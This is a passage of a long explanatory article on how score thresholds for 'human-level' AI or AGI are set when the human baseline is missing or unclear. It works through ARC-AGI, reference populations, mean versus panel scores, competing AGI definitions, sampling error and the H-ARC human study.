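# Setting Benchmark Score Thresholds for General Intelligence When the Human Baseline Is Unknown

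## What a score threshold claims, and why the human figure is often missing

In June 2024 the nonprofit ARC Prize set 85% as the grand prize score for its new AI contest and said publicly that this was the average human score. The contest used ARC-AGI, a collection of small visual puzzles that most people find easy and that AI systems of the time mostly failed. A day later the nonprofit withdrew the comparison because the published studies had tested people only on an easier training set, so nobody knew the human average on the contest puzzles (ARC Prize, 2024).

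In AI research, people often name a score on a reasoning test and say, or let others say, that a machine that reaches it will be at human level or have general intelligence. Supporting that claim requires a figure for how people do on the same questions. Often there is no such figure, it comes from different questions, or nobody can say whose score it is.

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon of interest. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the key. Each question, puzzle or game in a benchmark is called an item. In the simplest case, the score is the share of items the test-taker solves, so 17 out of 20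 is 85%.

A threshold is a score that someone sets in advance and considers meaningful to pass. A human baseline is the score that a stated group of people gets on the same items under stated conditions. Because a threshold is chosen rather than measured, one that matches no baseline is not wrong in itself, but people can mistake it for a human baseline, as they did with the 85%.

### Four jobs for one number

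How much a wrong threshold matters depends on what people use it for. In a prize competition, the stakes are mostly money and effort. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* for 2026 offers $700,000 to the first eligible agent to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, the third benchmark in the series, which consists of small interactive games that come without instructions. Nobody wins and some entrants give up if the organiser sets the threshold too high, while a threshold that is too low makes the sponsor pay for something it did not want. In both cases, the entrants knew the rule when they signed up. An organiser can also award a prize without a threshold. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* for the same year keeps 85% as the stated objective but awards the grand prize to the top score.

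A "human-level" headline is more demanding because it also makes the score a statement about people. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, from March 2026, explains below its headline that the human baseline is the second-best of ten first-time players on each game, who is untrained but hardly typical. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* concluded that OpenAI's model had passed human parity, using a different baseline, the median number of actions among players who completed a level. That median excludes players who never finished the level. Both choices are defensible, but a reader who sees only the word "human" will not know that they differ.

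The cost of an error here is a false belief about when machines caught up. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human*, a widely used kind of chart with results from 1998 to 2023, puts human performance at zero on every benchmark and the first AI result at −100. If *s* is a system's score, *s*₀ the first AI score and *h* the human figure, the height of the line is

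100 × (*s* − *h*) / (*h* − *s*₀).

Suppose the first system scored 40% and the newest scores 85%. If the human figure is 80%, the chart puts the newest system at +12.5, well above the human line, but if the human figure is 90%, the same system is at −10, below the line.

On ARC-AGI-3, the score itself is calculated from a human figure. Under the rule The Decoder described, the score for each level is (human actions ÷ AI actions)², capped at 1. An agent that takes 20 actions scores 25% on a level if the human reference is 10 actions, and 56% if it is 15. A target of 100% therefore requires the agent to use no more actions than the human reference on every level, so the prize money depends on the human figure too.

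On Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, several questions about general AI depend on a benchmark score. Their resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide how and when a question settles, must be exact enough that two strangers would settle it the same way. A badly chosen threshold can meet that requirement and still mislead when somebody quotes the forecast as a date for human-level AI. The date is too late for that purpose if the threshold is above what the intended group of people would score, and too early if it is below. The question's author can't easily change the threshold once people have made predictions based on it.

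The last use of a threshold is to define general intelligence, or to form part of a definition. The direction of an error matters most here, and whether it is worse to set the threshold too high or too low depends on whether passing is treated as necessary or sufficient. ARC Prize wrote in 2024 that beating ARC-AGI was "necessary, but not sufficient" for artificial general intelligence (AGI). If passing is necessary, a threshold that is too high is the worse error because it excludes systems that are as general as people are. If it were high enough, most people would fail the test too. A threshold that is too low only makes the test a weak filter. It becomes the more dangerous error if passing is treated as sufficient.

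GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 with one of two harnesses (the software around a model during a test), but ARC Prize still declined to call it AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Passing a set of closed, deterministic games can't establish that ability, wherever the passing mark is set.

One number is often used for several of these purposes. The 85% was originally the score needed to win a prize, but it became a claim about how average people perform. An error that would have been harmless in the contest rules was therefore misleading in the publicity.

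### How often the figure is missing

The best count comes from Bean and colleagues, who started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. They narrowed these to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models or substantially changed one. Twenty-nine experts then answered a fixed list of questions about each paper, including whether it presents a human baseline on the task. The study's codebook records 146 yes answers and 305 no answers to that question.

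Those answers add up to 451, six more than the number of papers, and the 32.4% that the main text gives for human baselines matches the larger total. The share is about a third on either count. The coding is a bigger source of doubt. In a sample of 46 papers that were each coded by two people, agreement beyond chance averaged 0.524 over all the questions, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Whether a human baseline is present is probably easier to judge than most of what they coded, but the coding doesn't justify a figure more precise than "about a third".

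The count is also lenient, since it includes any human baseline, regardless of who took part or how many people there were. It does not assess how well researchers carry out such studies, which a separate review of 115 baselines has examined. The 305 papers without a human baseline are not necessarily flawed, because a benchmark used only to rank models against each other does not need one. The missing baseline becomes a problem when someone, often not the original developer, attaches a human-level threshold to the benchmark. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that industry labs release without peer review, and the share with a human baseline could be quite different there.

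*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) does advise developers to state human performance, explain how they measured it, and say whether the group was average or expert. This is one of its 46 criteria for a good benchmark, which it applied to 24 well-known benchmarks.

| Points | What the developers have done |
|---|---|
| 0 | Given no human performance and no reason why it does not apply |
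| 5 | Mentioned human performance in passing, without a measurement or explanation |
| 10 | Given a figure but not how they obtained it |
| 15 | Given a figure and explained how they obtained it |
| n/a | Built a task that a human cannot complete |

The scale is a useful checklist but a rather lenient grade. A benchmark earns 10 points for reporting a human figure of unknown origin and none for reporting no figure, even though the unexplained figure is the one that can mislead. Reuel and colleagues also weight all criteria equally, and the human figure is only one of 14 in the design category. A benchmark with full marks on the other 13 and no human figure would average 13.9 out of 15, well above the 10 that they regard as reasonably good. That is fine for judging general quality, but a high BetterBench score doesn't ensure that a human-level threshold has any basis.

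### Why developers do not measure it

The most obvious reason a benchmark lacks a human figure is the cost of testing people. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and paid each participant $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game completed. People attempted about nine games per session, so each attempt cost roughly $12.78 before bonuses. If each person came only once, the session fees would total about $57,500, with recruitment and staff costs on top. A funded nonprofit can afford that, but it is a lot for a university group to spend on one row of a results table when the benchmark is only one of its several papers.

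Those people had no special knowledge, but a human baseline for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, requires mathematicians. At an assumed but plausible five hours per problem, a single attempt at each of 300 problems would take 1,500 expert hours. The people who wrote the problems cannot help because they know the answers. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that involving domain experts depends on a group's resources and connections, and they had in mind mostly advice on design, which takes much less of an expert's time than attempting the problems.

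Secrecy also makes it hard to measure a human baseline. Developers hide test items to keep the answers out of models' training data, but everyone who takes the test sees the items. ARC Prize limits access to its private evaluation set to a small number of trusted parties, which is a sensible way to protect a contest but makes it hard to test several hundred strangers. A developer can instead test people on public items and assume that the hidden ones are equally difficult. That is sometimes true, but the developer has to show it without outsiders' results on the hidden items.

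Some benchmarks also pose a problem that more money cannot solve. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of expert-level questions from across the sciences and humanities, and nobody knows all those fields. A classicist who sits the whole exam will fail the chemistry questions, for example, so the average score of individual experts would be low and a poor measure of expertise. One could instead give each specialist only the questions in their own field and add up the results, but the total would not be any real person's score. BetterBench allows "n/a" where a human cannot complete the task, and it is unclear whether this covers a test that no individual can complete but a large faculty perhaps could.

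### Three states of ignorance

"The human baseline is unknown" can mean different things, and what one can do about it depends on which of them is true.

Sometimes no group of people has taken the test under recorded conditions, so the human average could be almost anything. This is easy to overlook when the developers have checked the items by hand. In the same post that withdrew the 85% comparison, ARC Prize wrote that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI tasks, on the grounds that people had verified them all. But this shows only that at least one person can solve each puzzle. If ten people each solve exactly one of ten puzzles, and no two solve the same one, every puzzle is solved even though the average score is 10%.

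In other cases, people have taken the test, but with different items. In June 2024, for example, ARC-AGI had human results on its training set but a target for its evaluation set. Such results are better than none, because we often know the direction of the error. ARC-AGI's training puzzles were easier, so people would presumably have averaged a lower score on the evaluation puzzles, and a system that matched the training-set average there would have done better than the average person. Estimating how much better would have required giving both sets to comparable people or finding some other link between the sets.

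Other human figures come from the right items but an unclear group of people. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) calls measures of human performance "often unreliable" and gives the example of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that was for years the main test of image recognition. Its baseline for "human performance" consists of the annotations of a single graduate student, and readers can't tell from that label whether the student was very good at the task or rather careless. The uncertainty in an average over *n* people is roughly their spread divided by √*n*, but the spread can't be estimated from one person's score, so the uncertainty can't be either.

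Adding people shrinks that uncertainty but does not identify the group. A thousand anonymous volunteers from a puzzle forum would give a very precise average, but only for people who volunteer on puzzle forums. Not knowing who was tested is also the hardest gap to fix later. New testing can supply a missing score, and a comparison study can link two sets of items, but if the developers kept no record of who took part, the old figure stays ambiguous and somebody has to measure again.

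## Choosing which people and which statistic the threshold stands for

Suppose ten people take the same test and score 20, 25, 30, 35, 40, 50, 70, 80, 85 and 95%. Their mean is 53%, their median is 45%, and their maximum is 95%. A system that scores 48% beats the median but not the mean, so whether it passes "the human score" depends on which figure the organiser uses. A different ten people would give different figures, and so might the same ten with a second try at each item. A "human-level" threshold therefore can't be given a number until somebody specifies the reference population (the people the figure represents), the statistic that turns their scores into one number, and the test conditions.

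### Which people

Taken literally, a "human" baseline covers everyone. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), a paper on placing AI systems and groups of people on common scales, calls the whole world population an ideal reference but notes several problems. The largest countries would dominate the figure. It would also include babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, so AI might reach it more easily than the level of a healthy, educated sample. Education also doesn't raise every ability equally. The paper suggests that students who take PISA, an international school test, may be above the world average in metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and below it in customary knowledge.

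A common compromise is to use adults with some schooling. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (a high-school diploma in the United States). They want to capture the full range of human ability, but also to predict how systems will do in real situations, which require knowledge that people usually acquire by adulthood and through formal education.

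In the United States, the DeepMind rule excludes few people. *Have We Reached AGI?* (2024) reproduces census figures for Americans aged 25 and over in 2022: 9% had no high-school diploma and 37% had at least a bachelor's degree. Suppose that on some benchmark people without a diploma average 35%, people with a diploma but no bachelor's degree 48%, and people with a bachelor's degree or higher 65%. These scores are invented but not outlandish. The average for all adults would then be 53%. The DeepMind rule would raise that target to 55%, and requiring a bachelor's degree would raise it to 65%. The rule would probably matter more in a country where fewer people finish secondary school, and Burnell and colleagues do not say which country the sample should represent.

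Graduates are a sensible reference group for a claim about office work that graduates mostly do, but a poor one for a headline about "people", since nearly two thirds of American adults are not graduates.

Many baselines come from crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. *GAIN* (2026), which tests whether language models comply with a rule, deviate from it or escalate the decision, recruited workers aged 23 or older with job experience and excluded students and full-time homemakers. Seven workers judged each of 1,200 scenarios, which gave 8,400 decisions. They received the same instructions as the models but answered with toggle buttons, and dummy scenarios were used to identify workers who weren't paying attention. The work was careful, and few groups could afford to hire specialists at this scale. But the baseline describes attentive people with work experience who take online jobs,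 and each filter may have changed the score.

Crowd workers' answers can also show that an answer key doesn't reflect how people respond. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 crowd workers a sample of 30 items from each of nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, morality and reading other people's intentions. On average, the workers agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. On one task, judging whether a remark is supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. A threshold of 100% on that task would require a system to disagree with most people about half the time. The study used ratings on a slider instead of the usual multiple choice, which may have lowered agreement somewhat, but keys that overrule most people's judgment are clearly a problem for subjective items, because the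 "human score" then partly measures how typical the key's writer was.

Specialists are the right reference when the claim is about work that only specialists do. The median adult would score close to zero on a calculus exam, so beating that score shows very little. But it is hard to decide who counts as a specialist. People who once took a calculus course, people who use calculus every week and people who teach it could all be called skilled, yet the three groups would produce quite different baselines.

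### Mean, median, percentile or best score

The mean has the practical advantage that it can be estimated even if each person answers only some of the items, as long as the items are assigned at random. However, a few very good or very bad scores can move it. In the list of ten people above, four high scorers pull the mean eight points above the median.

The median is closer to what most readers understand by "the typical person", and a system above it has outscored half the group. However, calculating it requires a comparable score for each person. Seven answers per scenario are enough to calculate an average, but not to identify a median worker unless each worker judged a reasonable number of similar scenarios.

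Some developers instead take a majority vote on each item, which scores higher than most of the individual voters. If seven people each answer 70% of items correctly, independently of one another, at least four of them will be right on 87% of items. Ying and colleagues object that majority labels discard the disagreement between people. They distinguish human-level performance, meaning equal accuracy, from human-like performance, which also includes similar errors and a similar spread of answers. A score threshold can only support a claim about human-level performance.

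A percentile generalises the median and gives the share of the group that a system outperforms. If the true share is *p* and the sample has *n* people, the standard error of the estimated share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A system that beats 50 out of 100 people could plausibly beat anywhere from 40% to 60% of the population. High percentiles need larger samples, because only about one person in a sample of 100 is above the 99th percentile, and the estimated threshold depends heavily on who that person is.

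The best individual score is an even worse choice because it rises with the number of people tested. Suppose scores in a population follow a normal distribution with a mean of 53% and a standard deviation of 12 points. On average, the best of ten people from that population will score about 71%, the best of 100 about 83%, and the best of 1,000 about 92%. Whoever sets the threshold can therefore make it harder or easier to reach by changing how many people they test.

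### How a 53% average becomes a 99% panel score

When several people try each item, the panel score is the share of items that at least one of them solves. A study can state a different minimum, and ARC Prize required at least two people in its human study for ARC-AGI-2.

Suppose ten people try an item and each has a 0.53 probability of solving it, independently of the others. The probability that nobody solves it is 0.47¹⁰, or 0.0005, and the probability that exactly one person does is 10 × 0.53 × 0.47⁹, or 0.0059. The probability that at least two people solve it is therefore about 0.994. If every item is like this, individuals average 53%, while a panel that gets credit for each item at least two members solve scores about 99%. A system that scores 60% is then 7 points above the individual average and 39 points below the panel score, even though both figures come from the same people and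 items.

The gap depends on panel size and on how evenly difficulty is spread across items. In every row of this table, the average individual score is 53%, and an item counts as solved if at least two people solve it.

| Chance that one person solves an item | Panel of 3 | Panel of 5 | Panel of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% on every item | 54% | 85% | 99% |
| 76% on half the items, 30% on the rest | 54% | 73% | 93% |
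| 96% on half the items, 10% on the rest | 51% | 54% | 63% |

When some items are much harder than others, a larger panel raises the score less. A panel of ten will almost certainly solve the easy items, but most of its members' successes on them are redundant. On a hard item that each person has a 10% chance of solving, the chance that at least two of the ten solve it is only 26%. In the extreme case, everybody solves the same 53% of the items and nobody solves the rest, so the panel also scores 53%.

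Differences between people don't have this effect. If five people solve everything and the other five solve nothing, the average is 50% and the panel score is 100%.

A panel score, which counts an item as solved if at least two people solve it, cannot be converted into an average individual score without results for each item. A panel score near 100% is especially weak evidence about the average, because ten people who each solve 40% of equally hard items would still score 95% as a panel. If the developer also discards every item that fewer than two people solved, the panel used to select the items will always score 100%.

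Panel scores are still useful because they show that the items are solvable, so a system's failure can't be blamed on impossible questions. They are also a reasonable comparison for a system that gets many tries, since a model with a 53% chance on each of ten independent tries would also get at least two right 99% of the time. Panel scores are the wrong comparison for a claim about an average person, as are pooled team scores such as those for FrontierMath.

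### DeepMind's ten faculties

A single benchmark needs one human figure, but a definition of general intelligence usually covers many abilities and so also needs a rule for combining them. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

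The protocol is to test a system on a broad set of private tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to the human sample, and calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms. This gives a profile of ten percentiles, one for each faculty. Burnell and colleagues do not set a pass mark, but they describe what three profiles would mean. A system below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness. A system above the median on all ten should do well in many real situations. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, although Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions from that result.

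They mention the sample maximum as a somewhat stronger test but set it aside because its uncertainty is hard to quantify. Their illustration confuses the two standards, since the text describes a hypothetical system as reaching the 99th percentile while the caption describes it as beating the sample maximum. The standards differ little in a sample of 100 people, but in a sample of 10,000, about a hundred people score above the 99th percentile.

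The profile improves on a single total because a strength in one faculty cannot hide a weakness in another. But few people are above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would be. The real share is higher because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If scores were jointly normal and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, it would be one in eleven.

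Burnell and colleagues write that such a system matches at least 50% of the sample, which is true for each faculty separately, but the half differs from one faculty to the next. Under the same assumptions, a system just above every median would outperform only about 9% of people on all ten faculties. This strictness matters most if passing is treated as necessary, because most of the people who supplied the baseline would fail. The argument for requiring the median on every faculty is that one serious gap, such as an inability to plan, could stop a system from doing work that most people can do. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that the link between each faculty and real-world performance still needs empirical support.

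### Percentiles of skilled adults

*Position: Levels of AGI* (2023), an earlier DeepMind proposal, uses a different population, adults who have the relevant skill. For example, only people who are literate and fluent in English count towards the percentiles for English writing. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues criticise an older definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, for leaving open "which people?"

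An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at least the 90th, and "Exceptional" (originally "Virtuoso") at least the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms all humans. Morris and colleagues think that Competent AGI best fits many existing definitions, but they match Exceptional AGI to OpenAI's definition, which requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. One person may therefore use "AGI" to mean a system at the median of skilled adults, while another means one in the top 1%.

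Restricting the comparison to skilled people prevents a system from passing just by beating people who never learned the task. But it also means the reference population changes from task to task, and the scheme doesn't define how much skill is enough to be counted. Morris and colleagues have trouble with this when they rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert. They do so because its pictures are better than most people can draw, but the Expert band requires it to beat 90% of *skilled* adults, a much higher bar.

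They also leave open how many tasks a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but probably not 100%, because individual humans are also inconsistent across tasks and are still generally intelligent. Requiring less than 100% avoids a standard that hardly any person meets. But until they specify the share, the scheme can't settle a disputed case, because "most cognitive tasks" could mean 60% or 95% of them.

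### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It excludes the combined knowledge of all such adults, so a panel's combined score would be the wrong standard. Its ten domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities based on a century of mental testing, and each is worth 10% of an "AGI score". GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for long-term memory storage.

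These percentages are shares of a checklist, so 57% does not mean that GPT-5 outperforms 57% of people. The scores needed to earn points are based on several human standards, and some have no stated human standard.

| Ability | Mark required | Human level behind the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Science subjects | 5 on an AP exam (US college-level exams for school students) | Often about the 80th percentile or better of those who take it |
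| Induction, full points | 90th percentile on Raven's matrices, a visual pattern test | A human population, not described further |
| Deduction | 86% on LogiQA 2.0 | Labelled "human-level" |
| Theory of mind | 87.5% on FANToM and 85.4% on ToMBench | Labelled "human-level" |
| Retrieval fluency | As good as the typical well-educated adult | Typical well-educated adult |
| Planning | 90% on two benchmarks | None given |
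| Visual reasoning | Above 80% on five benchmarks | None given |

Someone at the 60th percentile on Raven's matrices would get two of the four points for induction, despite scoring higher than most people. But a system gets full marks for science by doing well in only two of physics, chemistry and biology. Hendrycks and colleagues give totals for two models but not for a sample of people, so it is hard to say what share of well-educated adults would score 100%. They say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" individual who has mastered all the tested dimensions, and that "well-educated" does not mean having a college degree.

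*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, praises the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues for specifying its reference class precisely. A statistician would be less generous, because a group that is neither degree holders nor any other listable set of people can't be sampled. The definition therefore describes a standard of performance more than a population. Its strength is its breadth, which exposes gaps, such as missing long-term memory, that a high score on one reasoning test would hide. The total score can still hide them. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall with zero for memory storage, so they recommend reporting all ten domain scores.

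The choice between such standards can decide a public argument. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted that "AGI has arrived", referring to GPT-6 Astra. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered no evidence or definitions. According to *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, a blog post by the consultancy Forrester, Marcus then turned to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence, although he had helped write *A Definition of AGI*. A system could be above the median of skilled adults on most tasks and still fail a test of mastery in every domain, so both sides could be right about the system and disagree only about the threshold.

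### Stating the threshold completely

The statement should include the test conditions because they can change the score as much as the choice of people does. Burnell and colleagues want people and systems to have the same instructions, response format and tools. Morris and colleagues leave tools as an open question that may depend on the task, and suggest that a self-driving car should perhaps be compared with a driver who has modern safety aids. *A Definition of AGI* disables search when testing for false recall and allows it for current affairs. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds that *A Definition of AGI* does not specify whether performing when prompted is enough, or whether the system must also act on its own initiative.

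*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, calls for developers to report how many people took part in the human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited, their performance statistics, the test conditions and any important differences from the AI test. If the baseline is called "expert", the report must name the fields of expertise. A threshold also needs a statistic, an attempts rule (how many answers per item each test-taker may give) and a margin of error.

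With invented figures, a complete statement would read:

> A system passes if it solves at least 25 of the 40 private items (62.5%) in version 2 of the benchmark, with two answers per item and no internet. This threshold is the median score, give or take one item, of 400 US adults on the same items. The adults were aged 25 to 64, had at least a high-school diploma, and were recruited by quota to match the census. They were given two answers per item, 90 minutes, and pen and paper, but no internet.

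## Measuring the human baseline

Replacing the invented figures in such a statement with real ones requires testing people. *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) draws on measurement theory and earlier work on AI evaluation to recommend how to design, run and report human baseline studies. It turns the recommendations into a checklist and applies it to 115 published human baselines. It concludes that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI reliably, even though developers often use the results to call a model "super-human".

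Some of the 115 figures may still be right, since a careless study can land near the correct number, but readers can't tell when one has. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which takes much of its advice on human baselines from Wei and colleagues, lists small samples as a common fault and warns that developers sometimes shorten or change the test they give people to save money.

### From recruitment to report

Ideally, a baseline study would recruit a random sample of the reference population, but that is expensive, and many researchers take the people they can reach. *PICon* (2026), which tests whether chatbots that play a person give consistent answers, interviewed 63 people recruited by snowball sampling, in which participants bring in people they know. The sample leaned towards Koreans as a result, and the paper acknowledges that this limits how representative the baseline is.

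Their rule for when to stop recruiting is a bigger problem. After each wave they compared everyone interviewed so far with everyone interviewed before that wave, and they stopped at 63 people because no comparison showed a significant difference. But most people were in both groups. In the last comparison, 63 people against the first 53 of them, the ten newcomers would have had to average more than two standard deviations away from the rest to produce a significant result. An average can pass this check and still be imprecise. It is better to calculate the sample size in advance from the precision the study needs, as Wei and colleagues recommend. The format for reporting AI evaluations proposed in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) also includes a justification of the sample size.

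The next choice is which items each person sees. If the benchmark is too long for one sitting, researchers can give each participant a random selection. *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026) uses this design for its baseline, with 300 senior medical students and 1,737 questions. Six students answered each question, so each student answered about 35. The baseline is the share of students who chose the reference answer, averaged over all the questions. Six answers give only a rough estimate of one question's difficulty (the standard error is about 20 percentage points if half of all students would get it right), but most of that error cancels out over 1,737 questions.

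*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) suggests leaving out items so hard or frustrating that people stop trying. This is reasonable if the AI system's test also leaves them out. Otherwise, the human baseline will be too high, like one measured on ARC-AGI's easier training puzzles.

A person taking a benchmark has to learn the interface, remember the rules and stay alert for the whole session, and a model doesn't have these problems in the same form. Cowley and colleagues recommend running a small pilot to check whether people understand the task and whether it tires them, and randomizing the order of items so that fatigue doesn't always affect the same ones. They also point out that online participants have different screens, which matters if the images are small. The instructions can be the same for people and models. ARC Prize's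 *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people and machines received the same prompt, and that neither was told whose test it was.

Humans and models should also get the same number of attempts. Time is harder to match, because a minute of computing has no obvious equivalent in human minutes. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state the time allowed and the time a typical question took. Its sample text describes a fictional study in which experts get eight hours, a limit based on a pilot with three other experts.

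Pay affects how people use that time. If they receive a flat fee for the session, they can raise their hourly wage by hurrying. A bonus for correct answers discourages this, but it has to be large enough for people to care about.

Some participants will still click through without reading. To identify them, Cowley and colleagues recommend attention checks and easy items with a clear right answer. Attention checks are safer, because someone who fails an easy item may be careless or may find it hard. If researchers remove everyone who fails the easy items, they also remove some of the least able people and raise the baseline. They should therefore write the exclusion rule before they see the scores, and report the average with and without the excluded people.

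Participants may now ask an AI system for the answers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem in trials that compare people with and without AI, where unsanctioned use contaminates the group that should be working without it. The same behaviour would contaminate a human baseline, which would then partly reflect AI performance. A ban is hard to enforce remotely. Supervision, which was used with the medical students, is a stronger safeguard, but it costs more and limits recruitment to people who can attend.

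Some participants will quit before the end. The researchers should keep those participants' partial answers and record how many people started, because a figure based only on finishers would reflect a self-selected group.

The details of the human baseline also need to be reported. Cowley and colleagues examined the human baselines behind claims that language models had outperformed people on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, and found that basic information was missing, including the variation between participants and, in some cases, their number. Major conference checklists help only a little. According to *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), those of the ACL (a language-processing association) and NeurIPS (a machine-learning conference) request the participants' instructions and pay, but neither has a targeted item for 14 of the 22 methodological concerns in the review.

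### Error from people and error from items

A human average depends on the luck of who takes the test and which items they get. The same ten people will average different scores on two sets of items. A study has to account for both kinds of chance.

Suppose *n* people each answer the same *k* items. Let *s*ₚ be the standard deviation of the people's scores, and *s*ᵢ the standard deviation of the items' success rates, where an item's success rate is the share of people who solve it. Then

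- the standard error from people is *s*ₚ / √*n*
- the standard error from items is *s*ᵢ / √*k*
- the two together give about √(*s*ₚ²/*n* + *s*ᵢ²/*k*).

The combined formula slightly overstates the error, because both terms include the luck in individual answers. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the average, or a little more if the sample is small.

On a 100-item test, the standard deviation might be 15 points for people's scores and 23 points for the items' success rates.

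| People tested | Standard error from people | Standard error from items | 95% interval for these 100 items | 95% interval for the wider pool of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.7 | 2.3 | ±10.7 | ±11.3 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 2.3 | ±3.0 | ±5.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 2.3 | ±0.9 | ±4.7 |

If the AI system takes the same 100 items as the people, the choice of items adds no error to the comparison, because an unusually hard selection is hard for both. Ten people are then enough to distinguish a human average of 53% from a system score of 70%, but not from a score of 60%. A hundred people are enough to distinguish it from either score.

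If the 100 items are instead a sample, and the threshold will apply to the whole pool they came from, the error from items stays at 2.3 points however many people take the test. Going from 100 people to 1,000 therefore narrows the interval by less than a point. If the system is tested on another 100 items from the pool, that selection adds a separate error of 2.3 points, and the interval with 100 people grows to about ±7 points.

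The formula for items also assumes random sampling, which benchmarks often don't use. The Decoder, summarising the review by Bean and colleagues, reported that about 39% of benchmarks rely at least partly on convenience sampling, or using whatever data is easiest to get. For such a benchmark, the wider pool is unclear, and 2.3 points is probably too optimistic.

The same formulas give the sample size. For an 80% chance of detecting that a system is 5 points above the human average on the same items, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need (2.8 × 15 / 5)², or about 71 people, if they know the system's score exactly. Kelly and colleagues set a stricter level of 0.5% for new causal claims in their trials, which would raise the number to about 120. Expert baselines rarely include nearly this many people. Even the fictional study in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a model write-up, has only 15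 experts. Their mean is 62%, with a 95% interval from 51.7% to 72.3%, so a score of 70% would not show that a system had beaten them.

For a fixed number of answers, it is better to test many people on a few items each. Ten people with 100 items each and 200 people with five items each both produce 1,000 answers. Scores on five items are noisier, so suppose their standard deviation is 24 points, compared with 15 for scores on 100 items. The standard error from sampling people is still only 1.7 points (24/√200) for the group of 200, compared with 4.7 points (15/√10) for the group of ten. The drawback is having to recruit 200 people and teach them all the task.

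A common mistake is to treat all 1,000 answers as independent. If 60% of them are correct, the formula for independent answers gives a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000), or 1.5 points, whether they came from ten people or 200. That is a fair approximation for 200 people, but with ten the real error is three times as large, because one unusually good participant supplies 100 of the answers. *Evaluation Cards* asks developers to explain this dependence between answers, which is easy to overlook when a results table gives only the total number of responses.

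### H-ARC as a model study

*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) is the most useful example of such a study because it tested people on every public puzzle in the original ARC-AGI and published each answer. The benchmark has 400 public training tasks and 400 public evaluation tasks. In each, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. An earlier study found that people averaged 83.8%, but it used only 40 of the training tasks.

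The participants were crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, recruited through a service that screens for reliable workers. They were between 18 and 77 years old, with a mean age of about 40. The analysis covers 1,729 people, 783 on the training set and 946 on the evaluation set. Each person normally received five tasks chosen at random from one set. About 12 people attempted each training task, and about 10 attempted each evaluation task.

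Participants first watched animated instructions, solved a simple practice task and passed a quiz on the rules, which they could retake as often as they liked. They built each answer by setting the size of the grid and colouring its cells. They had three attempts per task and learned after each only whether it was right. After the first attempt, they also had to describe the task's rule in words. Individual tasks had no time limit, and the session on the evaluation set took 29 minutes on average.

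LeGris and colleagues changed the procedure twice during the training phase. After the first 241 people, they cut the number of tasks from ten to five to reduce dropouts. After 340 people, they stopped participants from submitting the same wrong grid twice, because about 8% of wrong second and third answers had been repeats. The procedure was settled before they reached the evaluation set, so the training phase was in effect a large pilot.

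| Attempts allowed | Training set | Evaluation set | Evaluation set, range for dropouts |
|---|---|---|---|
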